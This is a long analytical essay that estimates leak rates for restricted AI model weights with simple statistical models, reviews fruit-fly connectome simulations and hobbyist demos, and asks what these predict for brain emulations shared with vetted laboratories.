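Six of the restricted files described so far went to recipients outside the organizations that made them: Stable Diffusion, LLaMA, SDXL 0.9, Miqu, OPT-175B and AlphaFold 3. Four of the six were public within about four months. That gives a leak rate of two in three, but the figure is based on very few cases and depends on which files are counted and over what period.

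### Which files to count

The rate for lent books depended on whether the lender counted all borrowers or only colleagues. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every informative account of probability faces this difficulty, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief rather than a frequency. So a forecaster has to choose a reference class and defend the choice.

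The question is whether approved people keep a file to themselves, so the main class should contain only files that approved outsiders held. It also needs a time limit, because some files have had much longer to leak than others. Six months is convenient, and any limit between about four and nine months gives the same count. Miqu leaked at most 123 days after its customer could have received it, and the first known copy of OPT-175B probably appeared after at least nine months. With no time limit, the count rises to five of the six files, or all six if the browser copy of AlphaFold 3 was unauthorized.

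A forecaster could reasonably count different cases. Stability AI was about to publish Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9 anyway, so a forecaster interested in files that owners mean to keep restricted might drop both, which leaves two leaks in four cases. A forecaster who wants to know whether a file will get out by any route should keep both and add NovelAI's stolen weights, which gives five leaks in seven cases.

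Adding hosted models to the count can produce almost any leak rate. If GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini count as four more files that stayed private, the share that leaked falls to 5 in 11. But each of these names covers several versions, and nothing in the method determines whether to count names or versions. Counting fifty hosted versions would lower the share to 5 in 57 without adding any information about approved recipients.

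### Laplace's rule

The raw share is a poor forecast when there are few cases. If six files out of six had leaked, it would make the next leak certain. Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a correction in the 18th century, while working out how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow. The estimate is

(leaks + 1) ÷ (cases + 2),

which amounts to adding one imaginary leak and one imaginary non-leak to the record. Laplace derived it by treating every possible leak rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely at first, then adjusting for what happened. For four leaks in six cases the rule gives 5/8, or about 63 per cent.

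| Files counted | Leaked within six months | Raw share | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with outside recipients | 4 of 6 | 67% | 63% |
| The same, without the two early leaks | 2 of 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Shared with outside recipients, plus NovelAI | 5 of 7 | 71% | 67% |
| The same, plus four hosted models | 5 of 11 | 45% | 46% |
| The same, but with 50 hosted versions instead of four | 5 of 57 | 9% | 10% |

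Applying the rule barely changes any of the shares, but choosing different files changes the answer from 10 to 67 per cent. The evidence is thin even within the main class, which has four leaks in six cases. On Laplace's assumptions, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true rate for that class is between 29 and 90 per cent.

Zabell (1989) traced two centuries of argument over the rule, ending with the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. De Finetti's approach works for cases that are *exchangeable*, meaning that someone betting on the outcomes beforehand would not care which case was which. Restricted models are not exchangeable. Anyone who knew that OPT-175B needed 16 data-centre chips, while SDXL 0.9 ran on a gaming card, would have bet on SDXL 0.9 to leak sooner. The 63 per cent is therefore a reasonable starting point when the forecaster knows only that a file is restricted, but a poor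 estimate for any particular file.

### The chance that one recipient leaks

Counting files also ignores how many people held each one. Suppose each recipient has the same chance *p* of leaking a file over some period, and that they act independently. The chance that one recipient keeps it private is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* of them do is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

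*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

OPT-175B offers the best evidence about *p* because Meta published the number of approved entities, which had reached 668 by late July 2022. The first known public copy appeared no earlier than February 2023, so as far as anyone knows, at least six months passed without any of the 668 leaking the file.

That doesn't make *p* zero, but it does rule out high values. If *p* had been 1 per cent, the chance of no leak would have been 0.99<sup>668</sup>, or about 1 in 800. The conventional upper limit is the value of *p* at which such a long silence would have had only a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>668</sup> = 0.05 gives about 0.45 per cent. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of recipients, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.)

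At that limit, the chance of a file shared with 20 recipients leaking over the same period would be 1 − 0.9955<sup>20</sup>, or 9 per cent. With 200 recipients it would be 59 per cent. These are the most pessimistic figures consistent with OPT-175B's first months. Laplace's rule gives a lower best guess for *p* of 1/670, or 0.15 per cent, which makes the chance of a leak 3 per cent with 20 recipients and 26 per cent with 200.

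The copy that surfaced in 2023 raises the upper limit to about 0.7 per cent. It doesn't change the best guess much, because one leak among 668 recipients is also a rate of 0.15 per cent, though over 9 to 17 months.

The number of LLaMA recipients is unpublished, so *p* can only be calculated by assuming one. For each assumed number, the table gives *p*, which is LLaMA's one leak divided by that number, and the resulting chance that a new file with 20 or 200 recipients would leak. All the chances are for a single week.

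| Assumed LLaMA recipients | *p* in one week | Chance of a leak with 20 recipients | Chance of a leak with 200 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 33% | 98% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 0.02% | 0.4% | 4% |

The LLaMA leak can thus support nearly any conclusion about a file with 200 recipients. The values of *p* in all four rows are probably also too high, because LLaMA attracts attention for having leaked so fast.

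Comparing the two Meta models is more informative. OPT-175B's upper limit of 0.45 per cent, spread evenly over the 27 weeks from late July to the start of February, is about 0.017 per cent a week. At that rate, LLaMA would have needed about 6,000 recipients to produce one expected leak in its only week. With 1,000 recipients, the chance of a leak that soon would have been about 15 per cent, and with 200, about 3 per cent. Meta might have been unlucky, but more likely *p* was higher for LLaMA. A recipient's chance of leaking seems to depend heavily on how much outsiders want the file, so *p* is probably not a fixed property of researchers.

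### Adding time

A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a file which has not yet leaked will leak. If the rate is constant, the natural estimate is the number of leaks divided by the files' combined time at risk. A file is at risk from the day its owner first shares it until it leaks, the owner publishes it, or the record ends.

Files that have not leaked add to the total time but not to the number of leaks. Statisticians call such cases *censored*, because observation ended before any leak. Counting time uses the evidence better than simply counting leaked and unleaked files, because a file that stayed private for two years adds 24 times as much to the total as one that stayed private for a month.

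| File | Months at risk | Leaked? |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | Less than 0.5 | Yes |
| LLaMA | 0.2 | Yes |
| SDXL 0.9 | At most 0.6 | Yes |
| Miqu | At most 4 | Yes |
| OPT-175B | Probably 9–17 | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3 | Up to 22 | Unclear |
| Total | About 31–44 | 5 or 6 |

AlphaFold 3 contributes 22 months whether or not Google had agreed to the browser copy, because that copy ended the model's restricted period. The lowest rate consistent with the table is 5 leaks in 44 months, or 0.11 a month, and the highest is 6 in 31 months, or 0.19 a month. At a constant rate *h*, the chance of a leak within *t* months is 1 − *e*<sup>−*ht*</sup>, so the chance within a year would be between 74 and 90 per cent.

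But the rate was evidently not constant. Three of the six files leaked within 17 days. Even at a constant 0.19 a month, the chance of three or more leaks that early would be only about 1 in 60. The constant rate is too low for the first weeks and too high for later months.

Each file may become less likely to leak over time, as the excitement fades and better models come out. It is also possible that no file becomes safer, and the record mixes files that leak easily with files that don't. Suppose half of all restricted files each have a leak rate of 2 a month, and the other half 0.05. The average rate starts at about 1 a month. After two months nearly all the high-rate files have leaked, and the average rate among the remaining files is 0.09, although no file's own rate has changed.

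The two accounts have different implications for an owner whose file has stayed private for a year. If each file's risk of leaking falls over time, the owner can relax somewhat and perhaps give more people access. If the file was always unlikely to leak, its safety depends on whatever made a leak unlikely, such as the expensive hardware needed to run it, and could disappear when that hardware gets cheaper. OPT-175B fits the second account better, because its public copy appeared after software had made large models easier to run at home.

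Splitting the record into two groups suggests that their leak rates may be very different. Stable Diffusion, LLaMA, SDXL 0.9 and Miqu leaked four times in a combined 5.3 months at most, a rate of at least 0.75 a month. OPT-175B and AlphaFold 3 leaked once or twice in a combined 31 to 39 months, a rate of 0.03 to 0.06 a month, which gives a 26 to 54 per cent chance of a leak within a year. Sorting files after seeing how long they lasted is bound to exaggerate the gap. Still, the division isn't arbitrary, because people could have known at the time that OPT-175B was hard to run and that AlphaFold 3 had free substitutes.

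Laplace's rule needs adjusting before it can be applied to time, because its answer depends on the unit. If a file has stayed private for two years, counting in years gives two trials without a leak, and a 25 per cent chance of a leak in the third year. Counting in months gives 24 trials, and applying the rule month by month gives a 32 per cent chance for the same year. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, proposed a version that doesn't depend on the unit. For a file that has gone *T* months without a leak, the chance of one in the next *t* months is *t* ÷ (*T* + *t*), which is about 33 per cent in this example.

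By the same formula, a file that has been private for one month has a 92 per cent chance of leaking in the next year, and one that has been private for five years has a 17 per cent chance. The first figure is far too high for an obscure file, since the formula uses only the file's age. But the pattern fits the record better than a constant rate does, because the estimated risk falls the longer a file stays private.

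### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

The best-known attempt to combine the number of people with the passage of time deals with conspiracies. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, set out to calculate how long people could have hidden a faked moon landing or a suppressed cure for cancer. If *N* people know a secret and each has a chance *p* of exposing it in a given year, the chance that it comes out within *t* years is

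*L* = 1 − *e*<sup>−*tφ*</sup>, where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

Ross's *Can You Keep a Secret?* derives this step by step. The expression for *φ* applies the per-recipient formula to one year, and the expression for *L* treats *φ* as a constant hazard rate.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated; and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. To calculate *p*, Grimes assumed that each secret had at least a 50 per cent chance of coming out by the time it did.

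| Secret | People counted | Years | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 1 in 244,000 |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 1 in 238,000 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 1 in 4,100 |

Grimes used the lowest value to favour conspirators as much as possible. Even so, no more than 1,257 people could keep a secret for ten years with less than a 5 per cent risk of exposure, and no more than 125 could keep one for a century. A moon hoax involving all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak would have a more than 95 per cent chance of exposure in under four years.

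Critics soon found a mathematical mistake. Grimes had also modelled conspiracies whose members gradually die, and in the graphs for these, the chance that the secret had already come out rose and then fell. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) repaired the equation. The mistake did not affect the results for groups of constant size, which include all the main conclusions.

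The model's inputs are a more serious problem. The figure of 30,000 for PRISM is the NSA's entire staff, but Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, thought that only hundreds of people, or even tens, might have known about the program. If 300 did, the estimate of *p* is 100 times too low.

The dates are debatable too. In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) objects that Grimes counted Tuskegee from 1947, when by Grimes's account penicillin had made the study unethical, although the deception began in 1932. Counting all 40 years would cut the Tuskegee estimate by more than a third, to below the value Grimes called the most generous. Miqu has the same problem because its starting date is unknown.

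Hagen's main objection is that all three secrets came out. Nobody can list the secrets that people have kept, so nobody knows what fraction of all secrets they make up. Grimes had conceded that this might bias the estimates upwards, but expected the deliberately large head counts to more than compensate. In a discussion started by nmrqip, Chris Bauch, the editor who handled the paper, replied that three estimates of *p* were better than none. That is fair, provided that people treat them as estimates for three very different secrets, with one estimate 60 times as high as the others.

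Grimes's estimates of *p* transfer poorly to restricted models. Stable Diffusion went to about 1,000 researchers and reportedly leaked in less than two weeks. Under Grimes's formula and estimates, the chance of a leak that fast would have been between 1 in 6,400 and 1 in 120. Leaking an image generator that was about to become free carried very little risk, whereas NSA staff risked prison for talking about PRISM.

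People also don't have to trust whoever leaked a model file, because they can run it to check that it is genuine. Hagen points out that two NSA employees and a telephone technician described the agency's spying before Edward Snowden did, but had little effect because they couldn't prove it. One working copy is enough to end a file's restriction, whereas a conspiracy may survive several leaks.

The formula also caps *φ* at 1 a year, because *φ* is a probability. Even a secret that a billion people know therefore has only a 1.9 per cent chance of coming out in its first week. The cap distorts the results for large groups but hardly matters for small ones.

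In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021), Grimes applied the same model using weeks instead of years. The 2016 paper estimated that the chance of exposure would pass 95 per cent after 3.17 years with about 714,000 drug-company employees, while the later paper estimated 45 weeks with about 887,000. Most of the difference comes from the change of unit, because the weekly version would have given 56 weeks for the original 714,000.

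In the later paper, Grimes let the number of people who know the secret grow with time. This is useful for modeling restricted release, because owners often approve recipients gradually, as Meta did with OPT-175B. Suppose an owner admits ten people at the start of each month for 20 months. By the end, 200 people have the file and have held it for a total of 2,100 person-months, compared with 4,000 if the owner had admitted them all on the first day. With a constant *p* per person per month, gradual release roughly halves the risk of a leak over those 20 months.

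### Cases missing from the record

Hagen's objection to Grimes also applies to AI models, because files that stay private are rarely reported. If ten more restricted files stayed private and went unreported, the true count is 4 leaks in 16, and Laplace's rule gives a leak rate of 28 per cent instead of 63. With 50 such files, it gives 9 per cent. OpenFold3's closed trial is probably typical of the missing cases.

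The bias is clearest with Miqu, which came to public attention only because it leaked. Stability AI, Meta and Google had announced the other five models, so an observer could have listed them before knowing whether they would leak. If Mistral or its competitors gave similar models to other customers who kept them private, those models are missing from the record. Without Miqu, three of the five models leaked, which gives a leak rate of 57 per cent by Laplace's rule.

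A researcher could avoid the bias by listing restricted releases as owners announce them, then checking each one after six months, a year and five years. This would probably give a much lower leak rate for restricted files in general. It might not change the rate for files that many outsiders want, because people notice when a popular model stays private for long, as they did with OPT-175B when LLaMA leaked.

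A count of leaks leaves out private copies, which biases the record the other way. If one unauthorized copy in ten eventually becomes public, files are copied without permission ten times as often as they leak. Nobody has measured this fraction. The omission matters less to an owner worried about public copies, because a private copy that someone later posts already counts as a leak in the estimate of *p*. But the leak rate could greatly understate the risk that a single criminal or a foreign government obtains a copy.

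### Recipients who differ or influence each other

The per-recipient formula wrongly gives everyone the same *p*. If 199 of 200 recipients each have a 0.01 per cent chance of leaking and the other has a 30 per cent chance, the chance of at least one leak is 31 per cent. Cutting the list in half at random would roughly halve that, because the reckless person would have an even chance of staying on the list. Removing only that person would reduce it from 31 to 2 per cent. Screening can therefore reduce the risk more than shortening the list, if the owner can tell who is reckless. It is unclear from the cases whether Meta's manual checks for OPT-175B screened out reckless people.

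It is also doubtful that recipients act independently. They read the same forums and arguments about openness, and form similar opinions about whether a file is harmless. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that people are eager to share a file, in which case *p* is 4.1 per cent for every recipient, and that otherwise *p* is 0.05 per cent. The average is still about 0.45 per cent, the upper limit from OPT-175B. But with 200 recipients the chance of a leak is only 19 per cent, compared with 59 per cent when recipients act independently.

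If recipients behave alike, the 668 entities with no known leak of OPT-175B are closer to a single observation than to 668. They show that one model in 2022 was of a kind that people didn't leak, but they are weak evidence about the next model. In that case, there is no basis for applying the 0.45 per cent limit to any other model.

Another difficulty is deciding what to count as a recipient, since the 668 were entities, not people. If each had five people, the upper limit falls to about 0.09 per cent per person. Suppose an owner shares a new file with 20 institutions, and 100 people at each can copy it. The owner might calculate a 9 per cent chance of a leak by counting institutions, but 83 per cent by counting people.

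Grimes's critics raised a similar issue. Hagen relays the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the people who exposed the three secrets had been a conspirator. Hagen answers that they all at least worked inside the institutions concerned. Miqu's leaker was in much the same position, as an employee of an approved customer. So for a file, *n* should be the number of people who can copy it.

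### Estimates that hold up

Approval alone does not reliably keep a file private if many outsiders want it and can run it. This conclusion doesn't depend on an exact leak rate, and it would hold however many obscure files had stayed private unnoticed. A file that many outsiders want and can run will more likely than not have a public copy within a year. Stability AI's two early leaks make the evidence look stronger than it is, but the LLaMA and Miqu leaks support the same conclusion without them.

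For files that few people can run, or that have good free substitutes, OPT-175B and AlphaFold 3 suggest that the chance of a leak in the first year is roughly a quarter to a half. This is probably too high, since files that never leaked and drew little attention are most likely to be missing from this group. A forecaster who thought the record omitted most of them could defend an estimate of 10 per cent or less.

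The advice to keep the number of people small also holds up, although the sizes of the effects in the worked examples do not. Hagen rejects Grimes's calculations but agrees that a larger group is more likely to be exposed, other things being equal. Ross adds that arguments of this kind can't rule out small conspiracies that never need new members. Likewise, the known cases don't show that a dozen carefully chosen people would leak a file, because none involved a group that small. Mistral's "few selected customers" come closest, but each could have had hundreds of employees.

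## Brain models today: open data and hobbyist copies

None of the files in that record held a model of a brain. Laboratories that share brain data nearly always share it with everyone. In late 2026, the closest thing to an emulation file that anyone can download is the wiring of a small animal's nervous system, along with simple programs that run it. In September, hobbyists had a fruit fly's wiring controlling video games within days of a journal article about it. The data were already open, so nothing leaked, but the episode gives some idea of how many people want such files and how quickly they can use them.

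### What a connectome contains

A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections, or synapses, between them. FlyWire, a project based at Princeton University, maps the 139,255 neurons of a female fruit fly's brain. MaleCNS, produced by the Janelia Research Campus in the United States with Google and two British institutions, covers about 166,700 neurons in a male's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.

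The table of connections between MaleCNS neurons takes up 1.1 gigabytes, according to Janelia's *Download the dataset*. The table is about a twelfth the size of the smallest LLaMA model and can be downloaded in nine seconds over a one-gigabit internet connection. The microscope scan behind it would take up nearly a million gigabytes uncompressed. Experts spent 44 person-years correcting the computer's tracing of the neurons, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026).

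The table doesn't specify how neurons respond to their inputs, so programmers have to add a rule for this to get a working model. Most use one called *leaky integrate-and-fire*, in which each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge it has built up, and fires when the charge passes a threshold. In the simplest version, which the neuroscientist Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, every neuron has the same settings. Each time neuron *j* fires, it changes the input to neuron *i* by *w* × *A<sub>ij</sub>*, where *A<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, with a minus sign if *j* inhibits *i*, and *w* is a single constant for the whole brain. Shiu's team found *w* by trial and error.

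*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) lists things that a connectome lacks, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, an emulation must follow the same internal rule as the brain it copies. Today's fly models include much of the wiring but use guesses for most of that rule.

### Eon Systems' fly

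On 8 March 2026 the San Francisco start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that followed a taste to some food, stopped to clean its antennae and then ate. Eon's co-founder called the fly "a real uploaded animal" (Andregg 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*) and claimed "91% behavior accuracy" for it, without defining the measure.

A more cautious account followed two days later. As Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains, the program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

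1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg, for example, activates taste neurons.
2. Shiu's model, running on FlyWire's connectome, works out how the activity spreads through the brain.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body.
4. Separate controllers turn those commands into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

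The claim to have uploaded a fly is weakest in the last two steps. A real fly has more than 1,000 of these command neurons. Eon used a handful, and its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affected the body. FlyWire stops at the neck, so the engineers could not trace the wiring down to the legs and used controllers that other researchers had trained to imitate walking flies. Eon described the model's vision as somewhat "decorative" because it hardly influenced behaviour. The simulated fly also couldn't form long-term memories and largely lacked internal states such as hunger.

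Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. The method is reasonable for predicting where a fly will go, but it means the walking, the most lifelike thing in the video, came mostly from the controllers, not the connectome.

### The digital sphinx

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, soon showed that a lifelike walk proves little. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how her team connected a simulated worm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body. The worm, *C. elegans*, has only 302 neurons and no legs. The body sent sensory information to the worm's neurons, and an artificial neural network learned by trial and error to turn their output into movements of the fly's legs. The team's "digital sphinx" walked realistically.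 A worm's wiring can't contain instructions for walking on six legs, so the training must have supplied them.

Srinivas Turaga of Janelia told The Transmitter that a random network connected to the body in this way might walk too. He added that Eon had not published enough detail to judge whether its model was more accurate than a random one. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the fly was not "a full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

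The same doubt applies to academic work. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used a fly's connectome as the controller for a simulated body and trained it to move in several ways. To find out what the wiring contributes, researchers need to compare it with scrambled wiring. Popular AI (2026), in *Fruit fly brain AI is real*, describes one such comparison from October 2026. On two artificial tasks, MaleCNS beat versions that kept each neuron's number of connections but changed its partners. Another study found no consistent advantage on a third task. Real wiring therefore seems to help with some tasks, but researchers can't tell how much just by watching a simulated fly walk.

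This would also make a leaked emulation harder to check than LLaMA's weights, which Matthew Di Ferrante could compare with Meta's own files. Someone without an official copy of an emulation might have to judge a leaked one by its behaviour alone, and a poor imitation could behave convincingly.

### Rebuilding the part that Eon withheld

Eon published code for its brain model but not for the link between the brain and the body, as The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted. This annoyed the blogger chemicalmind, who had been planning a similar project. *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?* describes how chemicalmind rebuilt part of the link on a laptop in about three days, using Eon's description, its public code and the same freely available virtual body.

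The copy was crude. The fly shuffled forwards and turned slightly left, which first looked like a decision to approach some sugar, but chemicalmind then realized that the program was directly stimulating a neuron that commands forward walking. The fly's attempt at grooming looked little like real grooming. The laptop needed at least ten minutes to produce five seconds of behaviour, which is less than a hundredth of natural speed.

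Still, the blogger, who was not a neuroscientist, had partly replaced a withheld component within days, much as DialoGPT's users found a substitute for the code Microsoft held back. This was possible because the brain model and the body were both public. If Eon had kept the brain model private, the blogger would have had to start from the connectome, and if the connectome had been private too, the blogger would have had nothing to work from.

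### MaleCNS and the September demonstrations

Janelia's *Release notes* date the first public version of MaleCNS to 5 October 2025 and the finished version to 8 June 2026. News coverage made it look new in September 2026, when *Cell* published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026). Google publicized the article in a social media post that had 16.8 million views by the time Popular AI reproduced it in October.

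| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 September | *Cell* published the article |
| About 5 September | Evan Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed MaleCNS steering a fly in the game Minecraft |
| 6 September | Alex Wormuth, a software engineer, announced a fly brain that was learning to play Doom, a shooting game |
| 7 September | Jessica Paquette posted a version that played Super Mario 64, with its code |
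| By 11 September | Lyra Bubbles had a fly playing Beat Saber, a rhythm game |
| By 14 September | A project called Stonkfly was using the connectome to trade cryptocurrency |

新智元 reported on the Minecraft fly, whose code was not yet public, and Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) covered the next two. *Fly Brain Connectome Used To Trade Stocks And Play Games* (Posch, 2026) credits Stonkfly to a developer whose username is nearly the same as Wormuth's, so Wormuth probably made it as well. The developer had not checked whether the fly traded well.

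Smith's two days are a poor measure of how long it takes to turn a file into a running model, because the finished connectome had been online for almost three months and he may have started before the article came out. The 11-month delay before Google publicized MaleCNS is more informative. Anyone could download the file during that time, but there was no comparable burst of projects. Demand for a brain file seems to depend heavily on how many people have heard of it.

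AI tools probably helped too. Smith credited GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, and Paquette described the Super Mario code as "100% vibe coded" with it, meaning that the AI wrote the program from plain-language instructions. The fly projects could also build on Shiu's published method, and most had a much easier goal than reproducing an animal's behaviour. 新智元 is therefore too generous to them when it contrasts Smith's two days with the decade or more that OpenWorm, a volunteer project, spent getting a simulated worm to wriggle. It concludes from this contrast that whole-brain emulation is coming within reach of individuals.

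In the Doom project, each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons, and a program converts the resulting activity into game controls. After more than 6,000 rounds, the fly still played badly, according to a PC Gamer article quoted in Slashdot's *Male Fruit Fly Brain Trained to Play Doom* (2026). The Beat Saber fly played well, but its developer had trained it on recordings of one song. The fly made little use of what it saw and could not play other songs.

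Mineault looked for the code behind the demonstrations and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. Some developers had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome, and others had trained the connections themselves. In either case, Mineault argues, "the connectome is beside the point". Getting an unaltered connectome to turn sensations into sensible movements is still a research problem.

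The demonstrations therefore show how soon hobbyists can make something move, which is much easier than running a brain faithfully. Someone with a finished emulation file would need to run it faithfully, but might have less work to do, because the file would contain the neuron settings that today's hobbyists have to guess.

These copies also don't count toward the leak rate, because nobody had promised to keep the data private. Janelia's licence lets anyone use MaleCNS for any purpose, including trading, if they credit the source.

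Many scientists and curious people were already using fly connectomes before the games. Codex, FlyWire's website for exploring them, had more than 53,000 users by September 2025, according to workshop slides from FlyWire (2025). Most used it only lightly, and about 10,000 had made more than 18 queries.

### Unease about virtual flies

Some people found the September projects disturbing. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly, and 新智元 describes a commenter who felt sorry for a simulated fly that couldn't smell anything. After Eon's March announcement, Braathen leaned towards thinking that the company's fly could feel pleasure and pain, but became much less confident after reading how it worked (*Trym Braathen's Quick takes*). Andregg wrote that nobody knows what the fly experiences, and promised it a rich environment, "not just a test box".

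Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly and that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". That is probably right about these models, which leave out most of what goes on inside a neuron and owe much of their behaviour to added programs. But there is no agreed test for consciousness, and the argument will weaken as the models improve.

The unease did not noticeably slow anyone down. Some people worried about torture, while others launched joke cryptocurrencies about the fly. Wormuth livestreamed his Doom program, which stimulates two of the fly's dopamine cells whenever it takes damage in the game. A worried observer might object to that design. A human emulation would surely get more sympathy than a fly, though perhaps not from everyone.

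### Whether any brain model is under restricted release

As of late 2026, no connectome or brain model appears to be under restricted release to keep it from the public. FlyWire comes closest. Anyone may download its published data for noncommercial use, and FlyWire (2024) posted a full set of connections in June 2024. But the project also has newer reconstructions, not yet published, that researchers in fly laboratories can apply to use. FlyWire requires these researchers to get agreement from the laboratories that identified the cells before presenting or publishing results based on the reconstructions.

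These rules protect scientists' credit for their work, and the data eventually become public. Posting the data early would be a leak like that of SDXL 0.9. No such leak is known, but few outsiders would have much use for data slightly newer than the free version.

Other projects restrict even less. The BANC project, which maps another fly's brain and nerve cord, offers its data for public download, and only people who want to edit the map need permission. The *Open Access Policy* for Fish1, a fish connectome, asks users to coordinate their work and credit one another. Eon's unpublished code is a different case because the company has not announced any approved outside recipients who could leak it.

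A laboratory may be sharing a brain model privately with a few collaborators, and outsiders would be no more likely to hear of it than of OpenFold3's closed trial. But connectomics researchers appear to have no experience restricting a file to vetted users. The first laboratory to try this with an emulation would have to borrow procedures from other fields, perhaps dbGaP's committee review or Google's marking of AlphaFold 3 copies.

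## What the leaks predict for emulations shared with vetted researchers

A fly emulation would probably be public from the start, because the connectomes behind it already are. The first hard choice about sharing is likely to concern a mouse emulation, whose makers might want other laboratories to study the file without letting everybody run it. Restricted AI models are the closest precedent. The table lists eight features that may have affected how fast those models leaked, and compares a future mouse or human emulation with LLaMA on each. "Lowers" means the feature would probably make the emulation leak more slowly than LLaMA did.

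| Feature | Mouse emulation | Human emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of recipients | Lowers with 20 laboratories, much less so with 200 | Lowers a lot |
| Strictness of vetting | Lowers somewhat | Lowers |
| File size | Almost no effect | Lowers for now |
| Hardware needed | Lowers for now | Lowers a lot for now |
| Public interest | Probably lowers, but could change quickly | Raises |
| Open substitutes | Lower, if another group publishes a mouse | None for a particular person, so no help |
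| Expected later release | Raises, if the owner announces one | No effect |
| Belief that the file may be a person | Lowers slightly | Lowers for most recipients, raises for a few |

### Approved laboratories

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The total is probably no more than 5,000 even with people in the neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. An owner who approved all 500 specialists would have about half as many recipients as Stable Diffusion had. People in such a small field tend to know one another, so a committee could find out a lot about an applicant, and a known leaker would struggle to find another job.

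These advantages mostly disappear with 200 laboratories. Five hundred specialists would come to two or three per laboratory, so the list would have to include drug researchers, chip designers and other people the owner had never met.

Strict vetting probably lowers the leak rate too, but the AI cases don't show by how much, because Meta screened applicants for OPT-175B carefully at a time when demand for the model was low. Neuroscientists' habits could make leaks more or less likely. Laboratories often keep their raw recordings and say in articles that the data are "available upon request". Experts told Zanichelli and colleagues that less than 5 per cent of existing data was public in any form. Researchers used to keeping data to themselves may find it easy not to share a restricted file.

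But the work they are used to guarding is their own. Researchers who build computer models of brains say a shortage of clean data is one of their main problems, and someone with an approved copy might see nothing wrong with giving it to a colleague who had waited months for permission. The colleague would then have the file without having promised the owner anything.

### File size

We can estimate the size of an emulation file by assuming 8 bytes (64 bits) for each synapse, which agrees with Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 8,000 terabytes for 10<sup>15</sup> connections. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so 27 bits are enough to identify the neuron a synapse leads to (2<sup>27</sup> is about 134 million). The other 37 bits can hold the synapse's strength, delay and other properties.

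The synapse counts for the fly and the mouse come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the companion website to the team's report. For the mouse, it gives a density of about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a brain volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. Human counts are less certain, so the table uses a tenfold range. The download times assume 220 megabytes a second, the speed that Presser, posting as shawwn, got from the leaked link to Meta's servers.

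| Brain | Synapses | File at 8 bytes each | Download at 220 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | About 50 million | 0.4 gigabytes | 2 seconds |
| Mouse | About 2.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> | 1.8 terabytes | 2.2 hours |
| Human | 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> | 800 to 8,000 terabytes | 42 to 420 days |

Meta closed that link within two hours of Presser's announcement. In that time, one person could have downloaded all of LLaMA six times or about 90 per cent of a mouse emulation, but at most 0.2 per cent of a human one.

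Size would therefore barely protect a mouse emulation, which would fit on an ordinary hard drive. It would protect a human emulation better. Anyone watching the network would have weeks to notice the download. Few people could afford to store the file, so there would be few mirrors, and the owner might get them all taken down.

However, the owner has to get the file to the approved laboratories, and whatever makes that practical also helps a leaker. A research network running at 100 gigabits a second could move 800 terabytes in 18 hours and 8,000 terabytes in just over a week. Alternatively, 800 terabytes would fit on 40 hard drives of 20 terabytes each, which a courier or a thief could carry.

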